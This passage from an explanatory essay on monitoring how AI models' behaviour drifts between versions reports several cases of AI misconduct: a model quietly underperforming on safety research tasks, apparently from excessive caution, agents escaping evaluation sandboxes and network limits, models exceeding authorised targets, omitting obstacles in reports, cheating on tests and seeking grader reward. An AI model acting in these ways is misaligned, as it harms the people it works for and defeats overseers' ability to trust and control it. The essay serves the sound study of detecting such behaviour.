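If the checklist items were independent, about 490 items per version of the tasks would be enough to reliably detect a difference of that size. A routine test could therefore have found the difference before the researchers did, but nobody had a reason to build one. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes OpenAI as saying that its monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment, and that in most cases the model's written reasoning contained no obvious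 decision to underperform.

Incentives may not have caused the gap. It grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning, and on some tests one of the graders scored quiet underperformance higher than both open refusal and full completion, but IT之家 reports that OpenAI could not establish whether this grader was responsible. When the researchers excluded every run in which Astra's reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt, the gap shrank to 0.75 points, so excessive caution is the simplest explanation so far.

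On other measures the same model looked better than its predecessor. OpenAI built a test after a July incident in which its agents escaped from a secure evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an open-source platform. In that test, when given a difficult or impossible task, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Yet Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. Both tests measured whether a model respects its limits, but their results favoured different versions. OpenAI based its test on a known incident, which may have made that particular behaviour easier to fix than the general tendency.

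OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but cancelled the release after internal tests. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes a model that was better at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within the user's limits and at reporting accurately what it had done. Version tracking worked in this case because the company found the regression before release and acted on it. OpenAI knew what to measure because it had been studying these behaviours since the summer's incidents.

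In November the company released GPT-6.2 Astra. In its own report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company rates the model as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. The new model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes the similar scores harder to interpret.

Outside organisations have started to measure how often different companies' models cheat. The security firm Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December. The firm pays for the public tests itself, although it also does private evaluations for AI companies. In 25 scenarios that offered a chance to cheat, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Fakti.bg's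 *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that the highest rates were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Differences that large are easy to see, but so far the tracker only compares companies at one point in time. It will show more about drift once it has results for several versions of each model. Even a low rate matters when an agent often has the chance to cheat. At 0.8%, an agent with 100 such chances a day would cheat at least once on about 55% of days.

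Successive versions of one company's model usually differ much less. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. In the cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, and the later GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Reliably detecting a difference of that size would take about 8,000 independent runs of each model. CyberScoop reports that AISI found no link between a model's capability and how often it cheats, and that the researchers suspect training methods instead.

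### What a line-by-line comparison shows

Engineers who maintain written rules can list every line that differs between two versions. The researchers at the Boston hospital found the accidental conditions this way after they restored the old lead alert from backup tapes. But such a list doesn't show all the effects of the edits.

The edit that removes the invented oxygen valve's contradiction at a reading of 93% changes a few words in two lines. The engineers could see its effects by running both versions on every combination of 31 readings (70% to 100%), 16 flow settings and two kinds of patient, which is only 992 cases. The results would include 80 changes at readings they had not been thinking about (88–92%), where patients with type II respiratory failure would no longer get extra oxygen.

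In larger programs nobody can try every case, and an edit can have effects far from where it appears, as happened with a compiler bug at Anthropic. In December 2024 its engineers added a workaround because the software sometimes dropped the most probable next token. In August 2025 they rewrote that code, believed they had removed the cause, and deleted the workaround. Anyone comparing the versions could see the deletion, but the workaround had also been hiding a separate bug in the compiler, the program that turns code into instructions for the chips. That bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated operations and on whether debugging tools were switched on.

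Reviewers can also miss an effect that is in the edited lines themselves. The fault that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning passed several human and automated code reviews and a series of tests, and it appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour. When Anthropic later had two of its models review the same change with the related code for context, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

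Some faults occur without any edit to the rule. The thyroid alert in Boston stopped working for new patients because a drug code changed elsewhere, so comparing the rule before and after the failure would have shown no difference.

Comparing the weights of two learned models has the opposite weakness. Chauvin and colleagues note that fine-tuning typically changes every weight, so a list of differences would contain billions of entries and be almost useless for understanding behaviour. Some systems also combine written instructions with a learned model. The instruction that hurt Claude Code's results was two sentences of plain English about length, which anybody could read in a comparison of versions. Its effect on programming depended on what the model had learned, and engineers could find that effect only by running tests with and without the instruction.

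### Learning between releases

If the hypothetical hospital updated its model every night, it would have 365 versions to compare each year. Testing each version against the previous one, with a 5% chance of a false alarm per test, would produce about 18 false alarms a year. Reducing that to one a year without lowering the chance of catching a real fault would take nearly twice as many test records.

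Nightly comparisons would also tend to miss slow drift, as a detector does when its baseline moves every month. If the policy loses half a point a month, a team using the hospital's 500 old records can reliably detect the loss only by comparing the current version with one from about ten months earlier. The team therefore needs to keep an old model in working order as a fixed reference, in addition to the latest version.

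Some changes in a model do not affect its ordinary answers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for such a change in saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run, before any safety training. They wanted to know whether the model did what its developers wanted or what it expected the grader to reward. Both usually lead to the same behaviour, so ordinary answers cannot distinguish them.

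The researchers made them conflict. They trained one copy of the model on invented documents which implied that the grader preferred one style of code and OpenAI's leaders preferred another. A second copy got documents with the preferences swapped. They then calculated

grader gap = rate of a style when the grader prefers it − rate when the leaders prefer it

A model that ignored both would have a gap of about zero. The gap tended to widen from early to late copies in the run, while similar gaps between other authorities, such as users and developers, stayed near zero. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to another model before and after training that taught it to hack rewards. On one style, the gap rose from 33 to 86 points. They argue that companies should look for this tendency during training, not only after release.

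A model can also do something serious before there is a finished version to test. Mint reports that on 20 September 2026 an agent in training at OpenAI got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot, although it was supposed to work offline. A monitor watching the agent's actions alerted staff after 15 minutes, and they stopped the run about two and a half hours later.
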